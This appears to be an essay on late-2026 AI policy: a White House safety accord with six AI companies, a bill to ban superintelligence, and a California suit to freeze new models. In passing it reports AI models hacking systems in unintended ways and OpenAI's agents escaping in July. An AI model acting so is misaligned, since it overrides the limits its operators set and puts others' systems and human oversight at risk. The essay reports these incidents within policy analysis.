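Trump did get the companies to promise something. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of checks:

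1. internal controls on what models can do and how they behave;
2. an internal team to confirm that the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's response to a run of safety failures, and its terms support that description. The companies agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, which had already happened, and the reported terms do not mention extinction. The requirement for an outside evaluator resembles Amodei's first step, so he may have had some influence on the text. He signed the accord but called it only "a start".

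The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that Trump had refused Amodei's third step, shortly after a summit with Xi Jinping. However, the White House had agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as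 a priority for the next Congress.

The bill came soon after the warnings, but Sanders had called for a halt to new data centres as early as December 2025, so he did not get the idea of restraining AI from the insiders. Their warnings strengthened his case, because the people who make the technology had conceded that it is dangerous. Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026) reports that he praised the company leaders' call to slow down but said it was "not enough", since people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes.

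When the atomic scientists fought over McMahon's bill, Congress was going to pass a law in some form, because somebody had to take over the Manhattan Project's plants. Congress has no such need to pass a law on superintelligence, and if it does nothing, the companies can continue. AI researchers therefore have to do more than improve a bill or delay a bad one.

### The companies' words in court

On 12 November, four non-profit groups asked the Superior Court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. A private plaintiff can sue under that law only after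 losing money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work, a kind of loss the California Supreme Court accepted from a doctors' association in 2023.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, then quotes industry leaders at length. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly", Musk's talk of "civilization destruction", and a statement in Anthropic's share prospectus that a catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. The plaintiffs accept the companies' warnings as true, writing in the introduction, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

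The plaintiffs are quoting the same statements as the critics who call the warnings hype, but for the opposite purpose. Their lawyers do not have to show that the statements were against the speaker's interest when made, because California's hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statements when the opposing side offers them as evidence. This exception also covers an executive's words if the company authorised that person to speak for it. Some of the quotations may not qualify, because Altman made several of his remarks about the end of humanity in 2015, before OpenAI existed.

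Admitting the statements as evidence would not prove the danger. The complaint says the defendants assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human, but Amodei's 25 percent covers bad outcomes in general. In the passage the plaintiffs quote, Mark Zuckerberg names misuse in hacking and biology and the need to keep control of superintelligence, but gives no odds. A judge would probably want independent experts to estimate the risk, and might also decide that the question belongs to the legislature.

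Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted the day after the filing that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. No ruling had been reported by early December. The companies will find it awkward to argue that their leaders exaggerated, particularly Anthropic, which repeated the warning in a document that investors can sue over. Amodei's second essay suggests a better defence. He wrote that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices and can be very small if they make the right ones. To use that argument in court, Anthropic would have to show what it has done to make the risk small, and the plaintiffs' lawyers could ask for the supporting documents.
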